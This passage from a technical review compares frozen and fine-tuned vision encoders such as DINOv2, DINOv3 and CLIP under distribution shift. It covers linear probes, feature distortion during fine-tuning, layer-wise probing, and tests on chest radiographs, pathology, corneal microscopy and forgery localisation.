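- DINOv2 trails OpenCLIP on ImageNet-R but not on hard photographs or corruptions, as expected if it saw fewer drawings.
- DINOv3 improved greatly on ImageNet-R. Siméoni and colleagues drew most of its training images from public Instagram posts, a source that contains many renditions.
- Web-DINO's training images probably included many drawings, yet it scores lower than DINOv2 on ImageNet-R.

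The models in these comparisons also differ in size, resolution or training method. A better test would be to train two encoders with the DINOv2 method, one on the natural LAION images and one on the mixture with renditions, and then train the same type of probe on photographs for each. Mayilvahanan and colleagues planned to release these datasets, so most of the work would be training the encoders.

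### Seeing an image and learning it

Similar images in the pretraining data don't guarantee that an encoder has learned to recognise them. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues studied this in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) using DomainBed, a collection that includes PACS and likewise tests models on a held-out domain.

They first measured how closely each test image resembled its nearest match among 400 million LAION images. This similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. They then measured alignment, the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for an image and CLIP's features for a text naming the correct class, such as "a photo of a dog". Alignment before fine-tuning was a much better predictor of accuracy after fine-tuning.

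The researchers discarded images with an alignment below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, or above 0.4, where the image often contained the class name as text. They split the rest into two groups at 0.21.

| Model | Accuracy, high alignment | Accuracy, low alignment |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CLIPood, a specialised method | 84.7 | 57.1 |
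| Trained on the target domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood's accuracy is 27.6 points lower on low-alignment images than on high-alignment ones, but not all of this drop is a failure to generalise. The model trained on the target domain also drops by 15.2 points, so the low-alignment images are inherently harder. The gap between CLIPood and that model is a fairer measure, and it grows from 6.3 points with high alignment to 18.7 with low alignment.

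Teterwak and colleagues call the two groups "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining", but alignment doesn't directly measure whether the pretraining data included similar images. An image can have low alignment because the object is small or the scene is cluttered, even if CLIP was trained on thousands like it. The comparison is also partly circular, because they sort images by how well CLIP matches them to their labels and then find that a classifier built from CLIP does better on the well-matched ones.

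They leave DINOv2 to future work, and their score requires a text encoder, which DINOv2 lacks. A substitute could compare each test image's features with the average features of labelled photographs from its class. This would show which images DINOv2 already groups correctly, but it would be just as circular and wouldn't show whether similar images were in the training data.

### Encoders and images with a known history

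The original DINO's exposure to test images is easier to check than DINOv2's because DINO was trained on ImageNet-1k, which is public and contains few renditions. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) uses DINO for this reason. Its method creates one synthetic image per class to train a classifier on top of a frozen encoder. With DINO's features, it produced recognisable examples of ten art styles that weren't copies of the nearest real paintings. This suggests that features learned almost entirely from photographs can capture artistic style, although the experiment doesn't compare DINO with a supervised network.

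Using new test images is another way to rule out copies of them in the training data. Leinberger (2026), in a master's thesis, rendered 3D models of ImageNet objects with controlled changes of viewpoint, material, lighting, background and fog. ResNet-50's performance dropped sharply. DINOv2 and DINOv3 lost much less, though they also did poorly on objects seen from above. The renderings were new, but the DINO models may have been trained on other computer graphics. As before, ResNet-50 is also a weak baseline.

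Medical scans are more likely to be unfamiliar in both content and style. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) infers that DINOv2's training data contained few or no medical scans, because Meta retrieved images similar to natural photographs. The inference is reasonable, but outside researchers can't confirm it because they don't have access to the 142 million images.

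## Effects of the classifier head, the layer and fine-tuning

A frozen encoder may do well on shifted images because of its pretraining or because its weights weren't changed afterwards. Most of the comparisons so far can't separate these explanations, because the frozen and task-trained networks had different pretraining. Experiments that start from one pretrained encoder and vary only the later training can. In these experiments, ordinary fine-tuning often made a good encoder much worse on strongly shifted images. But in the main experiment, training the head first and then fine-tuning did slightly better than freezing. The robustness therefore seems to come mainly from pretraining, and freezing is one way to avoid losing it.

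### Probing, fine-tuning, or one after the other

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared linear probes with fine-tuning on ten distribution shifts. They started from a CLIP ViT-B for the four ImageNet test sets and, for the other shifts, from ResNet-50 encoders pretrained with CLIP or a version of MoCo. They chose settings such as the learning rate by in-distribution accuracy and used the shifted images only for testing.

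| Labelled training images | Shifted test images | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | Photos, clip art, paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 24.2 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 | 17.9 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | 5.9 |
| FMoW, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 4.6 |
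| Living-17 (17 animal groups) | Other animals in the same groups | 77.8 | 82.2 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, a similar dataset | 82.4 | 85.1 | 2.7 |
| Entity-30 (30 broad categories) | Other members of the same categories | 60.7 | 63.2 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 |

The probe wins on eight of the ten. It loses on ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, the two sets that try to reproduce the original data.

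The third option is to train a linear probe, use it as the starting head, and then fine-tune the whole network.

| Method | In-distribution average | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Probing beats fine-tuning by an average of 7 points on shifted images, but by only about 1 point if DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are excluded. DomainNet is unusual because fine-tuning scored lower than probing even on new sketches (84.5% against 89.4%), perhaps because it has only about 20,000 training images. ImageNet has more than a million, so a shortage of labels can't explain the large gaps on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

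Probing and then fine-tuning beats the plain probe on nine of the ten shifted sets. On Entity-30 it is 0.9 points behind, which is within the uncertainty. The published averages imply an accuracy of about 60.5% for this method over the four ImageNet test sets, compared with 58.1% for the probe and 48.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. So the encoder can be fine-tuned without harming robustness if the head has been trained first.

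### Why a random head causes damage

Kumar and colleagues explain these results with a simplified network in which both parts are linear. The encoder $B$ turns an input $x$ into features $Bx$, and the head $v$ turns those into the output $v^\top Bx$. The rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds the correct answers. The argument goes like this:

1. Pretraining has produced good features, but the new head starts at zero or at random values, so the first errors on the training data are large.
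2. Gradient descent reduces these errors by changing the head and the encoder together. The gradient for the encoder is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

3. If the training inputs don't vary at all in some direction $u$, then $Xu = 0$ and the gradient has no effect on $Bu$. The features for that direction keep their old values.
4. The features for familiar inputs have moved, and the head has adapted to the moved version. It then gives wrong answers for shifted inputs, whose features have partly stayed where they were.

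In an invented example, each image is two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the right answer is $x_1 + x_2$, and every training image has $x_2 = 0$. The pretrained encoder computes the ideal feature, $x_1 + x_2$. A linear probe learns to multiply this feature by 1 and is then right on every image. Fine-tuning with a head that starts at 0 changes both the multiplier and the encoder's weight on $x_1$. With very small steps, it ends with a multiplier of 0.79 and the feature $1.27x_1 + x_2$. Since 0.79 × 1.27 is about 1, the answer is still right for every training image, but the output is now $x_1 + 0.79x_2$, so the contribution of $x_2$ is 21% too low. If the head had started at 1, the value the probe learned, the training error would have been zero and fine-tuning would have changed nothing.

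For the general linear case, they prove a lower limit on the error of fine-tuning under shift:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{shifted}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_*\|)}{(1+\|w_*\|)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

The two important quantities are $\varphi$, which measures how badly the starting head fits, and $\epsilon$, which measures how far the pretrained features are from ideal ones. The limit rises with $\varphi$ and falls with $\epsilon$, and if $\epsilon$ is large enough the theorem guarantees nothing. The other terms are the number of features $k$, the ideal overall weights $w_*$, the largest angle $\theta$ between the pretrained features and the directions missing from training, and the least variation $\sigma_{\min}$ of the shifted inputs in any direction.

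The limit applies at every step of training, so stopping early doesn't remove the problem. The proof that a probed head prevents the damage is weaker because it covers only perfect features, for which a probe alone would be enough.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the same property of gradient descent to explain why pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs. The two arguments are compatible because fine-tuning preserves what the encoder learned about unfamiliar directions, but the new head may no longer fit it.

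### Does this happen in real networks?

Early stopping didn't bring fine-tuning up to the linear probe's accuracy in practice either. When Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted test images, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and the linear probe 67.1%.

They also measured how far the features of Living-17 images moved. Fine-tuning moved the in-distribution features by 0.0188 on average and the shifted ones by 0.0167. As predicted, the in-distribution features moved more, but only by about 13%, whereas in the linear model some features don't move at all. Probing first had a much clearer effect, reducing the movements to 0.0011 and 0.0009. This is good evidence that a probed head protects the features, but weaker evidence that uneven movement fully explains the lost accuracy. *Feature Protection For Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2024) also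 reports large changes in pretrained features during fine-tuning and attributes the loss of accuracy on shifted data to them.

Another possible cause is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on the simplest features that predict the label. Freezing doesn't remove this bias, because a linear head can also rely on the wrong features, as the measurements of linear head bias showed. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* re-examines the three methods for both causes.

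The probe's advantage depends on good features. With an older MoCo encoder that was about 10% less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning reached 71% accuracy on shifted Living-17 images, compared with 66% for probing. MAE is probably a more extreme case, since it handles corruption far better fine-tuned than frozen. The theory also assumes that pretraining covered inputs like the shifted ones, so whether freezing helps could depend on which images were used to pretrain the encoder. Medical scans and forensic images, which the next section covers, may not meet that condition.

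The experiments explain why a fine-tuned classifier might do badly on renditions, but they give no direct evidence about ImageNet-C because none of the ten shifts is a synthetic corruption.

### The missing half of DINOv2's check

Oquab and colleagues raised the ImageNet accuracy of DINOv2's ViT-g by 2 points, to 88.5%, by fine-tuning it, but they did not report the fine-tuned model's accuracy on shifted test sets.

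In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, fine-tuning CLIP's ViT-B raised its ImageNet accuracy by the same 2 points, from 79.7% to 81.7%, but left its accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A 18 points below the probe's. DINOv2's ViT-g is much larger and was pretrained differently, so it might lose far less, or nothing. A fair test would train one DINOv2 encoder in all three ways and report accuracy on ImageNet-C as well as the natural shifts.

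### When labels are scarce

Fine-tuning usually needs many labelled images, so a frozen encoder is most attractive when few are available. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues tested models trained on few labelled images from ImageNet, iWildCam (wildlife photographs) and Camelyon17 (tumour scans). Their smallest training sets had 1,000 images from ImageNet (one per class), 1,370 from iWildCam and 3,000 from Camelyon17.

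The basic comparison used frozen encoders, with a simple classifier trained on top of each. Self-supervised vision transformers generally did better than supervised ones and convolutional networks, both in-distribution and under shift, but the best encoder depended on the dataset. MSN, a self-supervised method that matches masked and complete views of an image, was best on ImageNet and iWildCam. The original DINO was best on Camelyon17, where its small ViT-S beat its larger ViT-B.

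CLIP's broader training data helped on ImageNet but not elsewhere. When ViT-B encoders were compared using few labels, DINO outperformed both CLIP and a supervised ImageNet-21k network on iWildCam and Camelyon17, although DINO had seen only ImageNet-1k. On the same two datasets, supervised pretraining on ImageNet-1k also gave better accuracy under shift than pretraining on ImageNet-21k. In the earlier fine-tuning study on full datasets, however, ImageNet-21k was equal or better on both. Encoder rankings from tasks with many labels may therefore not hold for tasks with few.

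Singh and colleagues then tried several methods meant to make fine-tuning more robust, including probing first. They counted a method as successful only if it raised both accuracy on the shifted data and effective robustness. With the MSN ViT-B, the methods often failed on iWildCam even with all the labels. On Camelyon17 they often worked with all the labels but failed with about 3,000 or 15,000 images. The main exception was WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a zero-shot CLIP model with those of its fine-tuned version. It improved CLIP on both datasets, with few labels and with many.

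So probing and then fine-tuning does well on average, but not on every small dataset. All the methods' settings were also chosen on large validation sets, an advantage that a user with few labels wouldn't have. The Camelyon17 validation set has 33,560 labelled images, about eleven times as many as the smallest training set. With so few labels, a method with fewer settings to choose, such as a probe, is less likely to go wrong, but the study doesn't measure this benefit.

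### Robustness that fades during training

In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (August 2026), Yang, Shi and colleagues froze only part of a network, partway through supervised training. They tracked the first layers of networks trained from scratch on clean, labelled photographs. Early in training, these layers produced similar features for a clean image and a corrupted copy. The similarity then declined as training continued, more steeply for stronger corruptions. Deeper layers showed no such steady decline.

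Two methods keep the first layers close to their state early in training. One freezes these layers after a few epochs and trains the rest as usual. The other trains the whole network normally for a while, resets the first layers to a saved earlier version, and then lets them change only slowly. A normally trained ResNet-50 had 39.2% accuracy on ImageNet-C. Freezing raised this to 42.5% and resetting raised it to 43.1%.

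The two methods help less when combined with other training techniques. When Yang and colleagues added them to five common augmentation or regularisation recipes, the average mCE over four corruption benchmarks improved by 0.5 to 1.9 points, but clean accuracy usually fell by about 2 points.

Their own test with ResNet-18 casts doubt on their explanation that the first layers learn something robust and later lose it. Freezing these layers improved robustness at every freezing point tested from epoch 0 to epoch 40, with slightly better results for earlier freezing. At epoch 0 the weights are still random, so the layers haven't learned anything yet. Freezing may help partly because it stops the first layers from adapting closely to clean images, whatever state they are in.

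Supervised training on clean photographs can make low-level features more fragile, so there is some reason to expect freezing to help under noise and blur. Yang and colleagues didn't test this on DINOv2 or any other frozen self-supervised encoder. They also leave open whether the same loss of robustness happens during self-supervised pretraining, which lasts far longer than the 90 epochs for which they trained their ResNet-50.

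### Is the last layer the best place to probe?

Nearly all the scores so far come from probes on the last layer or the last few. A vision transformer has many layers, or blocks, and each adds to a running set of features called the residual stream. The steps inside a block also produce usable features. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained nearly 90,000 linear probes on features from eight points in every block of 15 vision encoders. The encoders were supervised ViTs, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2, with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. The probes used the average of the patch features and left out the class token, so the scores don't match those in the DINO papers.

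The table shows the versions with about 300 million parameters. The "best point" columns give the points gained by choosing the best probe instead of the one on the last layer's output.

| Images used for training and testing | DINOv2, last layer | Gain at best point | DINOv3, last layer | Gain at best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 99.0 | 0.1 | 98.8 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with speckle noise | 85.3 | 2.0 | 88.4 | 0.5 |
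| CIFAR-10 with motion blur | 87.4 | 1.9 | 87.5 | 0.0 |
| DomainNet paintings | 77.9 | 1.8 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| DomainNet sketches | 73.9 | 2.8 | 77.4 | 1.4 |
| DomainNet Quickdraw (simple doodles) | 59.6 | 8.4 | 61.0 | 7.0 |

Each probe in these rows was trained and tested on the same kind of image, so the results show what the features contain when labelled sketches or noisy images are available, not how robust the features are to shift. For DINOv3, the last layer is close to the best point in most rows, with doodles as the clear exception.

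The gains are also somewhat too high because Odonnat and colleagues picked the best point by test accuracy, which is why they call them "oracle" gains. An encoder with 24 blocks has 192 probes to choose from, and the corrupted test sets have only 2,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points. Picking the highest of 192 noisy scores could by itself produce a gain of about that size.

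Only one experiment in the study trained probes on clean images (CIFAR-10) and tested them on corrupted ones (five corruptions from CIFAR-10-C, at three severities). Averaged over the 15 encoders, the gain from moving the probe away from the last layer grew as the corruption became stronger, and the best point moved to earlier layers. So the last layer is often not the best place for a probe under strong corruption. The averages don't show whether this applies to DINOv3, whose last layer did well when the probe was trained on corrupted images.

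This is hard to exploit in practice because finding the best layer takes labelled images with the corruption in question, and someone who had those could also train on them. Odonnat and colleagues suggest always using the activations inside the last block's feed-forward network. This improved accuracy in 63.7% of the 270 combinations of encoder and dataset. For DINOv3, however, it raised average accuracy only for ViT-L (by 0.4 points) and lowered it for ViT-S, ViT-B and the 7B model. The main results come from training and testing on the same kind of image, so they don't show that it helps a probe trained on clean photographs and tested on a different kind of image.

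In a smaller experiment, the middle layers of a supervised ViT-B gave the best probes for images unlike its pretraining data, but after fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer. On CIFAR-10 images with strong speckle noise, fine-tuning reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the best probe on any layer of the frozen encoder and 60.1% for a probe on its last layer. When labelled images of the target kind are available, fine-tuning can therefore improve accuracy far more than changing the layer can. The experiment didn't test the fine-tuned network on other corruptions, where Kumar and colleagues' results give reason for concern.

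### How far features move

The choice of head or layer affects every accuracy score, so some researchers measure the features directly. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) altered an image at several strengths and measured how much the encoder's output changed, which requires no labels or classifier.

They first scale each feature vector to length 1. For an image $x$, let $P(x,k)$ be the version altered at strength $k$, with the unaltered image included in the set of strengths $K$. The measure, which they call DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the resulting feature vectors:

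$$r(x) = \min_{c}\ \max_{k \in K}\ \big\| f(P(x,k)) - c \big\|$$

Here $f$ is the encoder and $c$ is the centre of the ball. The radius is 0 if the features never change, and 1 if they spread evenly around the origin. For only two vectors, a radius of $r$ means an angle of $2\arcsin r$ between them, so 0.038 corresponds to about 4 degrees and 0.146 to about 17.

The researchers applied nine kinds of alteration at strengths meant to be realistic for photo editing, such as JPEG quality from 30 to 70. Under JPEG compression, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.038 for DINOv2's ViT-L and 0.084 for CLIP's. Under defocus blur, DINOv2 had the larger radius, 0.146 compared with 0.108 for CLIP. The table also shows how much accuracy two classifiers lost on ImageNet, from clean scores of 68.4% for CLIP and 86.6% for DINOv2.

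| Alteration | ViT-L whose features move less | Points lost, CLIP ViT-L, zero-shot | Points lost, DINOv2 ViT-g, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | DINOv2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Brightness | DINOv2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Contrast | DINOv2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Fog | DINOv2 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise | DINOv2 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Glass blur | DINOv2 | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| Defocus blur | CLIP | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Elastic warping | CLIP | 4.9 | 1.6 |
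| Frost | CLIP | 7.0 | 3.0 |

The result for defocus blur is surprising because DINOv2 was trained partly on blurred images. It suggests that this training doesn't remove all the effect of blur, so the earlier estimate of how much DINOv2's augmentations could explain its ImageNet-C lead was generous.

DINOv2's features moved less in ViT-g than in ViT-L under every alteration, which fits the fall in its mCE as model size increases, whereas CLIP's features generally moved more in the larger models.

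Within one classifier, more movement goes with more lost accuracy. Across the nine alterations, the correlation between the average radius and the drop in ImageNet accuracy was 0.92 for the CLIP classifier and 0.89 for the DINOv2 probe. Because these correlations compare alterations for a fixed encoder and head, they don't show that an encoder with a smaller radius will be more accurate than a different encoder with a larger one. The accuracy columns aren't a valid test of this either, because the classifiers differ in size and head, and the DINOv2 classifier doesn't use the ViT-L from the radius comparison.

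A linear head shows why the connection is loose. Suppose the head gives class $a$ a higher score than class $b$ by a margin $m$, and an alteration moves the features by $\Delta z$. With $w_a$ and $w_b$ as the head's weights for the two classes, the order stays the same as long as

$$(w_a - w_b)^\top \Delta z > -m$$

A small shift in the features can change the prediction if the margin is small, but even a large shift doesn't affect the choice between classes $a$ and $b$ if it is perpendicular to $w_a - w_b$. Encoders also differ in how widely they spread their features. DINOv2's KoLeo penalty, for example, pushes the features of different images apart. A shift of the same length could therefore be a small fraction of the distance between classes in one encoder and a large fraction in another.

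An encoder that gave every image the same features would have a radius of 0 and be useless. Liu and colleagues came close to this when they fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L to make the features of compressed photographs match those of the originals. With no other constraint on the training, the radius fell to 0.01 and zero-shot accuracy to 0.16%, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing. When they added a loss term that kept the features of clean images close to their original values, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was 68.0%, almost the same as before fine-tuning.

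The same caution applies to the feature similarities that Yang and colleagues measured in early layers, because features can stay similar under noise simply by carrying little information. Feature movement is most useful for finding which alterations affect a given encoder, especially without labels. Comparing two encoders also requires measuring their accuracy with the same kind of head on both.

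## Tests on medical, forensic and other specialised images

ImageNet and its variants test whether a classifier recognises familiar objects. Radiologists and forensic analysts often look for other things, such as faint textures or small irregularities, so good ImageNet results are a weak guide to how well frozen features will work on their images. On chest radiographs, fine-tuned networks with fewer than 90 million parameters outperform the frozen 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model. In image forensics, adapted DINOv3 encoders outperform specialised detectors, but the distortions they tolerate vary by task.

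### Chest radiographs

In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) trained and tested classifiers for findings such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, using 816,183 radiographs from seven datasets. They froze DINOv3's 7B model and trained a small classifier on its features. For comparison, they fine-tuned all the weights of ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B encoders pretrained on ImageNet labels or with the DINO methods. None of the encoders was pretrained on medical images.

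The results below are AUROCs for 512-pixel images. An AUROC is the chance, in per cent, that a radiograph with a finding gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 50.

| Dataset | DINOv3 7B, frozen | ConvNeXt-B, fine-tuned from ImageNet labels | ConvNeXt-B, fine-tuned from DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedi-CXR (children) | 69.4 | 74.0 | 73.6 |
| VinDr-CXR | 86.8 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 77.7 | 81.5 | 82.3 |
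| CheXpert | 78.9 | 81.6 | 82.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 78.9 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| UKA-CXR | 85.4 | 88.4 | 88.5 |

The frozen model trails the ConvNeXt-B fine-tuned from DINOv3 by 3 to 5 points, despite having about 80 times as many parameters. It also trails the ConvNeXt-B that started from ImageNet labels, so the fine-tuned models' advantage comes mostly from training on radiographs. The frozen model does about as well as one fine-tuned network, the ViT-B that started from ImageNet labels, but only on VinDr-CXR (86.8 against 86.4).

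The study didn't test a frozen ViT-B or ConvNeXt-B, or a fine-tuned 7B model, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning would add to a given encoder. The test images in this comparison also came from the same datasets as the training images. The scores therefore measure in-distribution accuracy on an unusual kind of image, not robustness to images from a new hospital.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues ran a cross-hospital test, but only with fine-tuned networks. They trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, using seven findings shared by all three datasets. At 512 pixels, AUROC fell by only 0.9 to 2.7 points, and the networks that started from DINOv3 remained the best. DINOv3's advantage as a starting point therefore carried over to new hospitals, but it is unknown whether its frozen features would carry over too.

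Another experiment replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones. On VinDr-CXR, making 40% of the labels wrong lowered the score of a ViT-B fine-tuned from DINOv3 from 90.3 to 77.9, while one pretrained on ImageNet labels fell only from 86.4 to 80.7. Pretraining that works well for new hospitals can therefore still work poorly when many training labels are wrong.

### Earlier results and other kinds of scan

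The 2023 paper *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* compared DINOv2 with DenseNet-201, a supervised convolutional network with 20 million parameters. On ChestX-ray14, a probe on frozen features from DINOv2's ViT-L reached an AUROC of 76.3, close to the fine-tuned DenseNet's 76.9, but on CheXpert the probe reached 82.1 and the DenseNet 88.2.

Fine-tuning didn't always help DINOv2. It lowered ViT-L's scores to 71.7 on ChestX-ray14 and 78.6 on CheXpert, but raised ViT-g's from 75.9 to 76.9 on the first and from 81.8 to 84.8 on the second. In organ-outlining tests, a frozen ViT-L with a trained decoder had a higher overlap score than a U-Net, a standard medical network trained from scratch, on abdominal organs (0.592 against 0.432). The U-Net scored higher on part of the heart (0.911 against 0.869). None of these tests used images from a new hospital.

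Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, tested mostly frozen DINOv3 encoders on a wider range of scans. The encoders did well on several tasks, but their features were weaker on whole-slide tissue images, electron microscopy and PET scans. Larger encoders weren't reliably better.

Tissue images are particularly prone to domain shift because hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten encoders made for tissue images and found that their features grouped images more by hospital than by biology. Classifiers built on these features tended to confuse different cancer types from the same hospital. *HERO* (2026) points out that a classifier on top of a frozen encoder inherits whatever scanner and hospital signals are in the encoder's features.

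In the simplest case, a new scanner adds the same vector $\delta$ to the features of every image. A linear probe's score for a class with weights $w$ then changes by $w^\top\delta$ on every image, which can make the probe misclassify many of them. Subtracting $\delta$ from the features would fix this without retraining the encoder. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) found that scanner shifts in one tissue encoder looked roughly constant across images, though real shifts are unlikely to be exactly constant.

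Brief fine-tuning can also reduce the hospital signal. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), 100 to 200 training steps improved robustness across hospitals for every encoder tested. However, the researchers used the same robustness score to decide when to stop training, and accuracy fell on some tasks. The encoders may have lost only a misleading hospital cue, or they may have lost useful biological information as well.

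### Corneal nerves

Doctors use the twisting of nerve fibres in the cornea as a sign of several diseases. In *Self-Supervised ImageNet Representations for In Vivo Confocal Microscopy*, Ouan, Moreau and Bozek (2026) trained classifiers to grade this twisting on a four-level scale. They trained and validated the classifiers on 1,500 microscope images and tested them on 403 images from another dataset. DeepGrading, the main task-trained model they compared against, also needs maps that trace the nerves.

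In the table, weighted accuracy and specificity are averages over the grades, with each grade scored as a separate yes-or-no question. The paper's weighted sensitivity is easier to interpret because it equals the share of images that received the right grade.

| Classifier | Weighted accuracy | Right grade | Weighted specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-B, frozen | 78.6 | 69.6 | 81.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B, frozen | 67.5 | 52.2 | 78.5 |
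| DINOv2 ViT-L, frozen | 76.8 | 66.3 | 86.0 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B, frozen | 74.3 | 61.9 | 84.2 |
| DINO ViT-B, fine-tuned | 84.3 | 78.0 | 84.8 |
| DeepGrading | 84.1 | 76.2 | 90.7 |

The original DINO, trained only on ImageNet-1k, has the best balance of scores among the frozen encoders. With 403 test images, the standard error of the "right grade" column is about 2 points, so DINO clearly leads DINOv2's ViT-B, but its 3-point lead over DINOv2's ViT-L could be due to chance. Ouan and colleagues don't establish why the older encoder did better.

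Fine-tuning DINO raised the share of correct grades by 8 percentage points, to slightly above DeepGrading's, without using nerve maps. DeepGrading still has much better specificity. Ouan and colleagues chose which encoder to fine-tune by its probe results, which they report on the test set, so the final score may be slightly too high.

This experiment tests frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same encoder on images from a second dataset. But it includes no score on held-out images from the first dataset, so it doesn't show how much accuracy either version lost on the second.

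### Finding edited parts of an image

Forgery localisation means marking which pixels of a photograph someone has altered. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors*, adapted DINOv3 to this task in two ways. One was full fine-tuning. The other was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a small trained correction:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

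If $W$ is 1,024 by 1,024 and the rank $r$ is 32, the narrow matrices $B$ and $A$ contain 65,536 numbers in total, about 6% as many as $W$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. LoRA still changes the encoder's features, so its results don't show how a fully frozen encoder would perform.

The score is F1, which is 1 when the marked pixels exactly match the altered ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

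$TP$ is the number of altered pixels the detector marked, $FP$ the number of unaltered pixels it marked, and $FN$ the number of altered pixels it missed. The table shows averages over several test datasets for LoRA with rank 64.

| Method | Trained on several datasets | Trained on one dataset of 5,123 images |
|---|---|---|
| Best specialised detector | 0.677 | 0.530 |
| DINOv3 ViT-S, LoRA | 0.712 | 0.502 |
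| DINOv3 ViT-S, fully fine-tuned | 0.630 | 0.221 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B, LoRA | 0.780 | 0.613 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B, fully fine-tuned | 0.726 | 0.110 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L, LoRA | 0.837 | 0.774 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L, fully fine-tuned | 0.826 | 0.681 |

LoRA beats full fine-tuning at every size, and by much more when training images are scarce. Yu and colleagues think LoRA better preserves the pretrained features, which would fit feature-distortion theory. But they report the same learning rate, 0.0003, for both methods. A rate that suits LoRA's small correction may be too high for training the whole network, which could explain some of the gap. They also selected each DINOv3 checkpoint by its average score on the test sets, which inflates the DINOv3 results somewhat.

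On chest radiographs, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning in every comparison, by 1.3 to 5.1 points of AUROC. With DINOv3's ViT-B on ChestX-ray14, LoRA reached an AUROC of only about 76, below the frozen 7B model's 77.7. The radiograph datasets each had more than 77,000 training images, so full fine-tuning had much more to learn from. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because LoRA also did better than full fine-tuning in the forensic test with several training datasets.

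### Why blur does more damage than noise

Yu and colleagues also degraded one test dataset, CASIAv1, with noise, JPEG compression and blur. These are the F1 scores at the highest level of each.

| Method | Original images | Noise | JPEG | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT-L, LoRA rank 32 | 0.907 | 0.892 | 0.806 | 0.479 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L, LoRA rank 64 | 0.908 | 0.887 | 0.805 | 0.356 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L, fully fine-tuned | 0.882 | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.322 |
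| Mesorch (specialised) | 0.840 | 0.770 | 0.655 | 0.294 |
| TruFor (specialised) | 0.821 | 0.678 | 0.494 | 0.130 |

The rank-32 model loses only 0.015 under noise but nearly half its score under blur, probably mainly because a detector finds an edited region by small mismatches at its edges, which blur smooths away. A blurred dog still has the shape of a dog, so a classifier that only has to name the animal can lose much more detail before it fails.

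Features that ignore fine detail can be robust for one task and inadequate for another. In a test with 100 ImageNet images, *Align & Invert* (2025) found that DINOv2's patch features stayed close to their original values under blur and reduced resolution. This stability helps with recognising objects. But if an encoder produced the same features for a sharp image and a blurred copy, no head trained on those features could use the detail that the blur removed.

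Yu and colleagues suggest another reason: a vision transformer tolerates noise because it combines the pixels within each patch, but blur mixes information across patch borders. This may contribute, but it can't fully explain the drop, because MVSS-Net, a convolutional detector, falls even further under blur, from 0.583 to 0.139.

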